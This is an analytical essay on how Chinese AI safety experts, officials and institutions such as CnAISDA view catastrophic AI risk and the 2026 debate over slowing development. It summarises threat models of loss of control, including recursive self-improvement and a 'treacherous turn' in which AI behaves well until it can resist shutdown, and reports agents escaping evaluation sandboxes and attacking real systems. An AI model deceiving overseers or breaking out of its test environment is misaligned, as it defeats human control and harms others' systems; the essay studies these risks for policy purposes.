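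Sharing could indeed put a country at a serious disadvantage. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often improves AI's capabilities as well. A method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. A state that fears its rival's AI more than it fears AI in general would refuse to share such a method. Sheehan notes that AI has no equivalent yet of the nuclear safety devices, so there is little of this kind to share.

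The signatories' plan to tie market access to compliance also poses a difficulty, because it would turn part of a public good into a club good. The plan may be necessary, since countries are more likely to break a rule that carries no penalties, but poorer countries might worry that safety requirements would slow the development they hope AI will bring.

### Xue Lan and Fu Ying

Xue Lan's argument starts with development. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he cited an analysis that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to Xinmin Evening News' *以善治促善智* (2024). He said people should take international AI safety very seriously, and he wanted more dialogue between governments, with scientists helping to improve international institutions. He also called on countries to break down the barriers between them. Days earlier, the UN General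 Assembly had adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity.

At the same conference he warned of major divides in digital infrastructure (Science and Technology Daily, 2024). These divides matter for safety because a government that cannot afford the computers to run advanced AI has little reason to care about rules for building it. If such a government will cooperate only in return for help with hospitals and schools, then work on AI safety has to include development aid.

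Xue said on the Sanders panel that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". This criticism is milder than an accusation of containment, and an American official who is sure of Washington's good intentions could make the same criticism.

Fu Ying's position has to be inferred mostly from the statements she signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. As a former vice foreign minister, she knows better than the computer scientists how the Chinese government receives Western proposals. The Venice signatories made a diplomatic argument as much as a scientific one when they wrote that countries could cooperate on AI safety even in a tense geopolitical situation, and they cited early international efforts as evidence.

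Fu is also the founding chair of Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) said that the first meeting of the American-hosted network of national AI safety institutes would lead global AI governance in a new direction. The briefing is not a statement of Fu's own views, however, and neither it nor her signatures answer the suspicion that AI safety serves the West.

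### The World Internet Conference paper

Zeng's most detailed proposals are in a paper on building a worldwide system for governing AI and keeping it safe. According to China Daily (2025), he and his co-leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, presented it on 8 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. China's internet regulator organises the conference.

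Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that AI could threaten strategic security, international peace and "even human survival". They expect the danger to grow as developers approach superintelligence. They use what they call the "barrel effect" to argue for including every country. A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and weak regulation in one country could likewise let a disaster spread to all of them. On this view, careful countries that form a group and shut others out make themselves less safe.

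They find three weaknesses in the current arrangements. Only a few countries take part in joint tests for the gravest risks, nothing adequately restrains those risks at their source, and there is no quick way to stop dangerous research. They propose:

- an international consensus on preventing AI from escaping human control, with rules for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology;
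- monitoring of the most advanced models, with joint tests in which all countries can take part;
- international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms;
- an emergency mechanism through which countries could together suspend hazardous research, restrict funding and the spread of technology, or halt a dangerous deployment.

The emergency mechanism goes further than the Ditchley signatories, who demanded that any system that crossed a red line be shut down along with its copies. The mechanism could suspend research before anyone has built such a system. Zeng and colleagues compare it with the emergency committees of the World Health Organization, and also refer to the convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents. Experts would discuss routine risks, and the gravest ones would go to national leaders.

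The paper criticizes Western conduct much more sharply than Zeng's 2023 speech did. Zeng and colleagues complain that a few countries set AI rules in "small cliques" and that developed countries' standards raise costs for latecomers. They cite UN figures showing that only seven of the 193 member states had joined all seven major recent AI governance initiatives, while 118 had joined none. They also say that some countries use export controls and technological blockades for strategic advantage.

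They therefore share much of the anger of those who see AI safety as a way to contain China, but direct it at chip controls and exclusive rule-making. They cite IDAIS and the CAIS statement as useful efforts to build scientific consensus. A Chinese official could agree with every complaint the paper makes about the United States and still take from it the idea that AI might threaten human survival.

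Zeng and colleagues also warn that large technology companies could win rules that are too lenient, which they call "regulatory capture". The capture reading raises the opposite concern, that the market leader will design strict rules. A government with that concern should be wary of tightening rules, while one that fears lenient rules should tighten them.

The paper condemns export controls, which is in some tension with its proposals for international governance of chips and computing power and for restrictions on the spread of technology in an emergency. These positions are compatible if countries may jointly impose limits that no country should impose alone. The paper also proposes that responsibility depend on a country's capacity, with the leading developers answering for the risks of the most advanced models. Rich countries accepted the same principle in climate diplomacy. It would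 have placed the heaviest duties on American companies, but Chinese companies would inherit those duties if they took the lead.

A long list of contributors makes it hard to tell which sentences are Zeng's own. The list includes people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, two companies that don't appear among the IDAIS signatories up to the Shanghai dialogue. The contributors "provided contents or comments", which commits them to much less than signing would.

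### The government's version

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, three months after Zeng's speech at the UN, and the two texts have a lot in common. According to a Chinese copy on Secrss, a cybersecurity news site, the government wrote that AI governance concerns the fate of all humanity and is a task all countries share. It supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, as MIRI notes, and Sheehan quotes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

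The two texts differ most in how they describe the danger. Zeng spoke of extinction and explained why it might happen. The government wrote of risks that are hard to foresee and of misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had come closer to Zeng's language at the July meeting, where he warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press a stop button.

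The texts also treat equality differently. When Zeng asked the Council to leave no one behind, he meant that every country should help set the agenda. The Initiative says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It also says AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's social system. For Beijing, equality therefore includes protection from foreign technology that might weaken the Party's control over public opinion, a protection the signatories did not ask for at Ditchley or in Venice.

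Official and semi-official writers have also changed the meaning of "public good". East View Press' *2024 World AI Conference* calls the Initiative itself "an important public good that China offers the world". Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧*, from the same summer, presents China as a responsible AI power that provides more public goods to the international community. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, Liu and Xu (2025), from a school of Marxism at a university in Chengdu, list a larger supply of AI safety public goods among the things China has done under its own security initiative.

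In Venice, the signatories described safety as something that countries lacked and would have to pay for together. These texts present it as something China gives to others, so the phrase now promotes Chinese leadership. According to AI Safety in China, Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI itself should be an international public good. His version implies that a country which withholds chips or models is denying others something that belongs to everyone. The signatories' version does not imply this, because a country can share safety tests without sharing chips.

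### Borrowed language

The overlap may exist because the signatories use official language so that officials will listen to them, or because the government uses their concern to gain influence over global rules.

The dates rule out the simplest form of the first explanation, because Zeng called for a central UN role before the Initiative was released. Some of the official language also came from the experts. Sheehan points out that the line about human control echoes the ethical norms that Xue's committee issued in 2021. But Zeng's circle moved closer to official language afterwards. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), an article by his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance on its website, gives the goal of AI safety as making AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", which is almost word for word the leaders'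 standard phrase.

The best evidence that the experts have their own purpose is that they go beyond the government's points about sovereignty and development. Zeng and colleagues also raise human survival, inspections modelled on those for nuclear technology, and a power to suspend research, all of which could apply to China.

The government had plenty to gain too. Zeng and colleagues complain that "discourse power" over AI is concentrated in a few countries, as Chinese leaders have complained about world affairs in general. Most of the 118 absent countries are poorer ones, whose support China wants, and a system centred on the UN would give them more votes than a Western-led club does. The paper also presents Chinese rules on labelling AI content as a reference for other countries. It deplores fragmentation but lists China's plan for a new World AI Cooperation Organisation as a contribution.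 Zeng also has official ties through the AI safety institute he heads in Beijing, which city government bodies set up in September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

American policy has made it easier for Beijing to present itself as a defender of AI safety. A July 2026 report from Fudan University says that the United States and some other Western countries have shifted their focus from preventing loss of control to competition and development. It cites Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the loosening of European rules. If the West is neglecting the danger, China can call for safety while giving up little, and look more responsible than the United States.

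Yet the government made little use of the opportunity at Wuzhen. Concordia AI found that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. If the government had seen the warning about human survival as a valuable diplomatic weapon, it would probably have used it at its own conference. Even after Xi spoke of "loss of control" in 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's forum thought it unclear whether China's leaders shared the international safety community's worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals.

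The first explanation therefore fits Zeng's work better, and the second fits the claim that China supplies public goods to the world. Both can be true of the same paper, since a document that helps an expert get heard can also earn the government some influence.

The two purposes would conflict if the dangerous research were Chinese. Zeng and colleagues do not say who would decide when research was dangerous enough to suspend. They suggest that the General Assembly could mandate a new UN platform. No country has a veto there, but the Assembly cannot order a state to close a laboratory. They also suggest conventions, which bind only the states that join. If other countries asked Beijing to stop a Chinese project, it could refuse and cite its own Initiative on the equal right to develop AI.

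## Accepting the risk without accepting a slowdown

Chinese scholars and policy advisers who discuss AI often repeat an old Communist Party maxim, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The word for security is again *anquan*, so under the maxim a slowdown is itself a safety risk. A country that falls behind may stay poorer than it needs to be or become vulnerable to a stronger rival.

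The maxim doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but "greatest" is hard to defend to someone who believes AI could wipe out humanity, because backwardness can't be worse than that. Anyone who accepts both the maxim and the danger must think that such a disaster is unlikely or far off, or that a slowdown wouldn't prevent it. It is quite reasonable to think a slowdown would fail if only China slowed down, but much less so if everyone did.

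Chinese officials already warn about AI while refusing to slow down. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks in his September essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime, while Beijing rejected the American calls for restraint. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The essay does not call for slowing down either, as the forum writer jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

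### Gao Wen's warning

Gao Wen is the best example of an expert who holds this position, because he described the danger well before most of the signatories did. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on the subject.

In 2021 Gao was the last of the seven authors of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. This is the paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote, the one with the muddled use of "consciousness". Its account of how people might lose control is clearer:

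1. People design the first AGI, and at this stage they can control it well.
2. The system starts to write its own rules for improving itself, and does this more efficiently than people could.
3. Each version is better at producing the next, until the system is far beyond human understanding (an intelligence explosion).
4. People can no longer tell whether it will go on obeying them.

If this happens, the paper warns, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". People would have to take countermeasures to get any other outcome.

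Gao and his co-authors also used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn". A weak system has good reason to behave well because people can switch it off, but that reason disappears once it is strong enough to resist them. They therefore doubted that observing a system early in development could show how reliable it would be later.

They complained that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about the safety of AGI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They mentioned a recommendation against active research on AGI as one view among several, and did not adopt it. They wanted explicit limits on what a system may do, monitoring that could interrupt it, and research into giving it human values. They thought an AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. They hoped that humanity could design a "controlled intelligence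 explosion".

The paper came out five years before Dario Amodei's essay in favour of a slowdown, so Gao's preference for safeguards over restraint can't have started as a reaction to the essay. The journal printed the paper, which warns about machines escaping human control, in a series on AI safety and the development of technology that China can control by itself (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控).

By July 2024 Gao sounded less worried. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen called for urgently rebalancing research towards safety.

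Gao is not confirmed to have signed any of the nine international texts. Sheehan discusses Gao's paper alongside the early joint statements and names several Chinese signatories, but not Gao. This is weak evidence that Gao didn't sign, since Sheehan names only some of the signatories and the pause letter's list is very long. It is also unclear whether Gong Ke, who spoke with Gao in Hong Kong in December 2026, signed any of the texts.

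### The Hong Kong forum

On 30 November 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published an essay about the speed of AI development. Amodei's was the second part of his September essay. Both said their companies had slowed internal work in recent months. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost".

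Two days later, Chinese experts discussed these calls at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. The *South China Morning Post* reported the session on 3 December. Kanchwala summarizes that report most fully in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The headline is exaggerated, because the speakers were academics and government advisers who were not speaking for the state.

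"Development is paramount," Gao said. He argued that regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and should focus on making systems trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or that could rewrite their own goals without human involvement.

Gong is executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. He said the pace of AI should depend on evidence and market forces, not on powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, which has both strict safety rules and constant innovation. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

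Xue Lan, who moderated, was the most cautious of the three. He warned that the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that he endorsed a slowdown or meant the remark as a reply to Gao.

The panel spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement, and the speakers reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. Gao has said publicly that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, that it is a long way off, and that regulators should meanwhile restrict only the systems that could start one. These views are consistent enough, but in the 2021 paper the explosion starts with recursive self-improvement. If that has begun, Gao needs a new reason for thinking there is plenty of time, and the reports from Hong Kong do not include one.

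Xinhua's story on the forum that evening left out the disagreement. It quoted the opening speeches, including a remark by Harry Shum, who chairs the university's council, that the question about AI has moved from what it can do to what it should do.

### The signatories who asked for a pause or a ban

Some Chinese signatories have backed much stronger measures than Gao would accept. Zeng Yi signed the pause letter in 2023, according to MIRI, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. None of the three is known to have publicly repeated those demands since slowing AI down became a major international issue in September 2026.

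Their silence may mean that they have changed their minds, or that journalists have not asked them. Agreeing in public also became more awkward after the foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering", because a Chinese scientist who repeated the demand would have seemed to side with him. Privately, some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang do not name these people, so it is unclear whether any of them are signatories, and they stress that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

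The prohibition is also compatible with more of Gao's view than it seems, because it covers only superintelligence. A scientist could sign it and still want China to develop every less capable system as fast as possible. Whether Yao thinks this way is unknown, but he has said that AGI is coming faster than he expected. The sooner superintelligence follows, the sooner the ban would have to stop someone's work.

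Such promises may be hard to keep, as Zhipu AI shows. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red line against AI that can improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and probably signed the prohibition too. The company now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. This would not necessarily cross the Beijing line if people at Zhipu approved and helped with each step, but if the model really trained itself, they would have little to do besides approve.

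### Distrust of motives

Experts who refuse a slowdown give different reasons, and the same evidence would not persuade all of them. Some don't believe the Americans who are asking for one, and Gong's remark about vested interests is an example. In September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made the charge in a form that people can check. It said that the companies calling for restraint were "accelerating on every front that matters", and named computing power, new models, preparations to sell shares, and rule-making.

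Anthropic's delay is evidence against this charge on one of those fronts, since a company that puts off its next model isn't accelerating it. But six weeks is short, and the announcement came from the company itself. A sceptic could also say that fixing thousands of security problems before training an expensive model is ordinary prudence that Anthropic has presented as a sacrifice. The outside evaluators who now work at Anthropic could help by confirming when training starts. If the delay grew to six months while a competitor released something better, the charge would be very hard to maintain.

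Chinese officials seem to object less to a slowdown than to what Amodei attached to it. In June and July, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found some coverage in mainstream Chinese media, but no official statements or major policy debate. The attacks began in September, when Amodei combined the proposal with tighter export controls and warnings about the Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang write that in such cases the Party "will invariably focus on the attack, not the proposal".

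This comparison is useful but isn't a clean experiment. Amodei's essay also set out a detailed plan and drew much more attention, so officials might have criticised it even without the passages about China. A better test would be for a leading American company to propose a slowdown without mentioning chips or distillation. If Beijing still called it containment, the distrust would be deeper than Sheehan and Zhuang think.

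Such a test would not sway the experts who told the *Global Times* that both the supporters and the opponents of a slowdown want to contain China. But Gong asked for decisions based on evidence, which implies that some evidence could justify a change of pace.

### Being behind

A Chinese expert could trust Amodei completely and still refuse to slow down, because China is behind. Eric Xu, a deputy chairman and rotating chairman of Huawei, has said that Chinese AI may not yet face such risks. If the danger comes from the most advanced systems, American companies will face it first, and Chinese companies can keep working while they watch what happens there.

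This reason weakens as China catches up. Suppose American systems reached a dangerous level of capability in July and Chinese systems are six months behind. Chinese laboratories will then reach it in January. If the gap is as small as the Stanford AI Index suggests, "not yet" may not last long. Tests on Chinese models would show whether they have reached that level better than rankings do, and Chinese researchers already run such tests for self-replication and deception.

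Being behind also gives China an economic and military reason to continue, which does not depend on how risky its own models are. This is the reason the maxim expresses best. This reason is a stronger argument against a limit on speed, which would prolong the American lead, than against a fixed ceiling on capability, which would let China catch up. An American slowdown that did not restrict China would help it, and Gao's reported objection was to restrictions on China's own industry.

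China also competes in areas of AI other than building the most advanced models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. A limit on only the largest and most capable models might leave much of that work unaffected, but it would still hold back the Chinese companies that want to build the best model in the world.

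Many Americans make the same argument in reverse. Thompson often hears that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Each country can therefore use the other as an excuse not to slow down, and each one's refusal makes the other's more reasonable, even if both believe in the danger.

A credible American commitment could break this circle, but the American government does not want one. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down and that Trump still intended to outpace China. A Chinese adviser looking for an American slowdown to match would have found only voluntary steps by a few companies.

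### A preference for targeted rules

Gao's own reason, which does not depend on American behaviour, is that if only some systems are dangerous, regulators can restrict those and leave the rest alone. A hospital program that reads scans cannot rewrite its goals, and a slowdown that delayed it would lead to more deaths without making anyone safer.

Gao's two categories are less precise than they sound. A bridge has a design limit because engineers decide what load it must bear and calculate whether it will. Developers don't decide what a large language model will be able to do in the same way. They train it and then find out, and the results often surprise them. The phrase "beyond its original design limits" could therefore cover almost every leading model if read strictly, in which case Gao would have unintentionally proposed a slowdown. It could also be read loosely enough to cover none,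 because a company can always say that it designed the model to be generally capable.

The category of systems that rewrite their own goals is clearer, and here Gao is closer to Amodei than the headlines suggest. Amodei wants a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. Gao would presumably restrict an AI that builds its successor, since it may also choose its successor's goals. They disagree about all systems short of that. According to Faisal, Amodei's proposed law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities and let an American safety body block unsafe jumps, so it would restrain systems that have shown neither of the traits Gao worries about.

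Xue's warning is the most serious difficulty for targeted rules, whether or not he meant it that way. A regulator who wants to restrict only the dangerous systems has to identify them before they do harm. If a company can't tell when its own model will cross a limit, an outside regulator will probably do worse. Gao's 2021 paper gives the same reason for doubt, arguing that good behaviour early on is weak evidence of how a more capable system will behave. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents went far beyond the test they were supposed to be taking.

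Evidence could therefore change Gao's position considerably if he applies his own standard. If tests reliably predicted which models would exceed their limits, his approach would be better than a general slowdown because it would provide the same protection while giving up fewer benefits. If models kept passing their tests and then exceeding their limits, regulators could no longer tell which models were dangerous and would have to restrain whole classes of them or accept the risk.

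Aviation is a good comparison for Gong's purposes, but its regulators stop companies more than he mentioned. A manufacturer has to satisfy them that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after a second fatal crash. An AI regulator with equivalent powers could order a company to withdraw its best model and wait for months, which many companies would experience as a slowdown. Few people describe aviation rules that way because people accept that evidence of safety should come first.

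Aviation also became safe because people learned from accidents, each of which killed a limited number of people. Regulators can learn the same way from AI failures that society survives, but nobody would be able to learn from the catastrophe in Gao's paper, so regulators would need to learn enough from smaller failures first. This is a strong argument for Gong's mandatory incident reports. His description of AI as something people build is less reassuring, because recursive self-improvement means AI systems do more and more of the building.

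Reporting incidents is also the part of his proposal that the two governments have come closest to accepting. According to the White House, they agreed at the September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Gong said they should now align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents each side must report. Agreeing on a definition will be difficult. If an agent breaks out of a test environment but does no damage, an engineer may consider it a very important warning, while a government may treat it as an embarrassing secret that it has no duty to share.

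Progress since the summit has been slow. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November, but Kanchwala reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold follow-up talks on AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

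## How expert warnings reach official bodies and documents

In November 2026 a writer in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue Lan's committee had used nearly the same words in 2021, as had the government in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Xue chaired the committee, so he certainly had a part in the 2021 text, but nobody has shown how the wording reached the other two. Chinese officials write new documents largely with phrases that are safe to use because they appeared in earlier ones, so a drafter in 2026 could have copied this phrase without knowing where it came from.

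Most other links between the signatories and the state are harder to establish. A document that lists a scientist as a drafter, or an official who credits one, would prove influence. A seat on an advisory body shows only that a scientist had the chance to influence a text. Similar wording shows even less, since officials also read foreign news, attend summits and hear from their own security services. Zhang Ya-Qin said in Venice that China had used the IDAIS statements in drawing up policy. He was well placed to know, but he helped convene the dialogues and did not name a document.

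### CnAISDA

The signatories' clearest success is an organisation. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts soon wanted one too. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, and Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. They also report that groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that seemed intended to become the Chinese institute, and that some websites claimed to represent one already.

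CnAISDA, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry, and each keeps its own work and identity. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might be there to handle administration or to represent industrial development.

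Andrew Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying stand out among those who built the network, and all four have signed IDAIS statements. Fu is not on CnAISDA's website, but she presented the organization in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not determine which department provided it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The head of one of the agency's centres spoke at CnAISDA's conference session in July 2025, which fits their suggestion but does not confirm it.

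Despite this support, CnAISDA appeared to start with no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and grown to more than 100 people. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models, but the network itself does not. Its website was only in English, and safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. This suggests that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions, although they believe the experts themselves are worried about catastrophe.

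The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris closely resembles the IDAIS statements. Its English version asks for scientific agreement on red lines and "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Venice signatories had asked for warning thresholds five months earlier, and several of them were now CnAISDA's best-known figures, so the similarity is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared phrase usually is. The Chinese version keeps "catastrophic or existential" but asks only for early warnings about such systems. Without thresholds, developers may have no agreed point at which to stop.

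In her article, Fu argued against the concern of Yoshua Bengio, a foreign co-signatory, about open-source models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but said that their openness helps people find problems, which is also the position that suits Chinese developers best.

Working with CnAISDA is awkward for Americans, partly because the US government has put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to foreign organisations. The academy was the local partner for the Beijing red lines and one of the institutions that did most to bring AI safety to China, so a Chinese official who suspects the United States of trying to contain China can point to the listing.

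A foreign idea can spread further in China once a Chinese body adopts it, as happened with a set of company safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to define levels of risk at which they would take safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and two more followed in 2025. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Nobody from those three companies was on any of the IDAIS lists up to the Shanghai dialogue. The three may have objected to signing alongside foreigners rather than to the promises, or may have found it harder to refuse an alliance guided by their own country's ministry.

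### The Third Plenum and the emergency plan

On 4 July 2024 Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Xi Jinping had recently praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Later that month the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

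The Party had been drafting the decision for months, so Yao's speech is very unlikely to have caused it, despite the timing. He or others may have made the same case privately, but no published evidence shows that they did.

The decision also didn't specify what the system was meant to prevent. It mentioned AI alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which might suggest large-scale harm, but the accompanying official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable. The decision's wording could therefore support work on the problem Yao raised or on unemployment, depending on who carried it out.

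Early in 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, adding AI *anquan* to a document that otherwise covers dangers such as floods, epidemics and riots. Officials are more likely to prepare for AI incidents if the plan includes them. But their inclusion does not show that the drafters expect a system to escape control, since a faulty program that shut down a hospital network would also be an AI incident.

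The Politburo discussed AI risk in April 2025, in only its second study session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". They think this may be a sign that CnAISDA's experts were influencing the leadership, which is plausible because the experts had asked for early warnings in Paris two months before. But Chinese officials use the same sequence of monitoring, warning and response for floods, and could have applied it to AI without help from computer scientists.

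### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The experts' concerns are much easier to recognise in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released in September 2025. The two bodies are TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that leading laboratories, universities and companies contributed, including Alibaba and Huawei.

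The framework covers nearly thirty risks. One passage concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches people who would use it to do harm, for example when a terrorist looks it up with an AI system. The IDAIS signatories would call this misuse, so a reader who searches official Chinese texts for "loss of control" can easily confuse this danger with that of AI escaping human control. The framework proposes keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of training data.

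The drafters address AI systems escaping human control in an appendix on trustworthy AI, which starts with the principle that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For "extreme situations" they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control", which resemble the immediate shutdown that the Ditchley signatories demanded. These controls only work if somebody realises in time that they are needed, and that step is the most likely to fail if Yao is right that intelligent models will deceive people.

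Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary on the framework that it brought the "existential risks that AI might bring" into policy, giving weapons of mass destruction and AI that becomes uncontrollable as examples. Sheehan and Singer do not credit any signatory with a particular passage. Experts certainly influenced the framework, since they are on its list of contributors. The people who signed the international statements probably influenced it too, but this is not certain.

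The framework is not binding, but parts of it may become binding. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Labels were an easy place to start because an inspector can see whether a picture has one. Checking whether people really kept the final decision would be harder, because the inspector would have to study how an organisation works.

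Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The regulator released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, which would have been the obvious place for a diplomatic gesture. The framework is therefore better evidence of what officials worry about than CnAISDA's English website. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk.

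Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has since warned in a safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". This resembles the intelligence explosion in the 2021 paper that Gao Wen co-wrote. If the idea came from a Chinese expert, that expert may not have signed any of the international statements, as Gao is not known to have done so.

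### Two official lists in September 2026

At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the internet regulator's cybersecurity bureau, named five AI risks (CCTV News, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). The second was a leap in the abilities of the most advanced models, and with it "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险), which Wang said required great vigilance.

This time "loss of control" had the meaning that the scientists give it. Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents under safety evaluation had escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacked real systems. In the reported remarks, Wang mentioned no scientist or international statement. The incidents are enough to explain the warning. The signatories may have prepared officials to take such events seriously, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would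 have worried a cybersecurity regulator anyway.

The fifth item on Wang's list was "technological hegemony". Wang accused certain countries of using export controls to disrupt supply chains, spreading their values through training data, and producing false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. Wang, a Chinese regulator, warned about both Western containment and machines escaping control at the same press conference, eleven days before Dario Amodei's essay.

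The accusation about test reports makes it harder for the signatories to get the independent audits they want, because officials who regard foreign test results as propaganda won't accept a foreign auditor. They may accept tests by Chinese laboratories, which makes the work in Shanghai and at Concordia AI more important than the researchers might have intended.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his list on 13 September in a magazine of the same regulator. The financial site JRJ reproduces his six risks in order:

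1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism, which threatens political security.
2. New models make it easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
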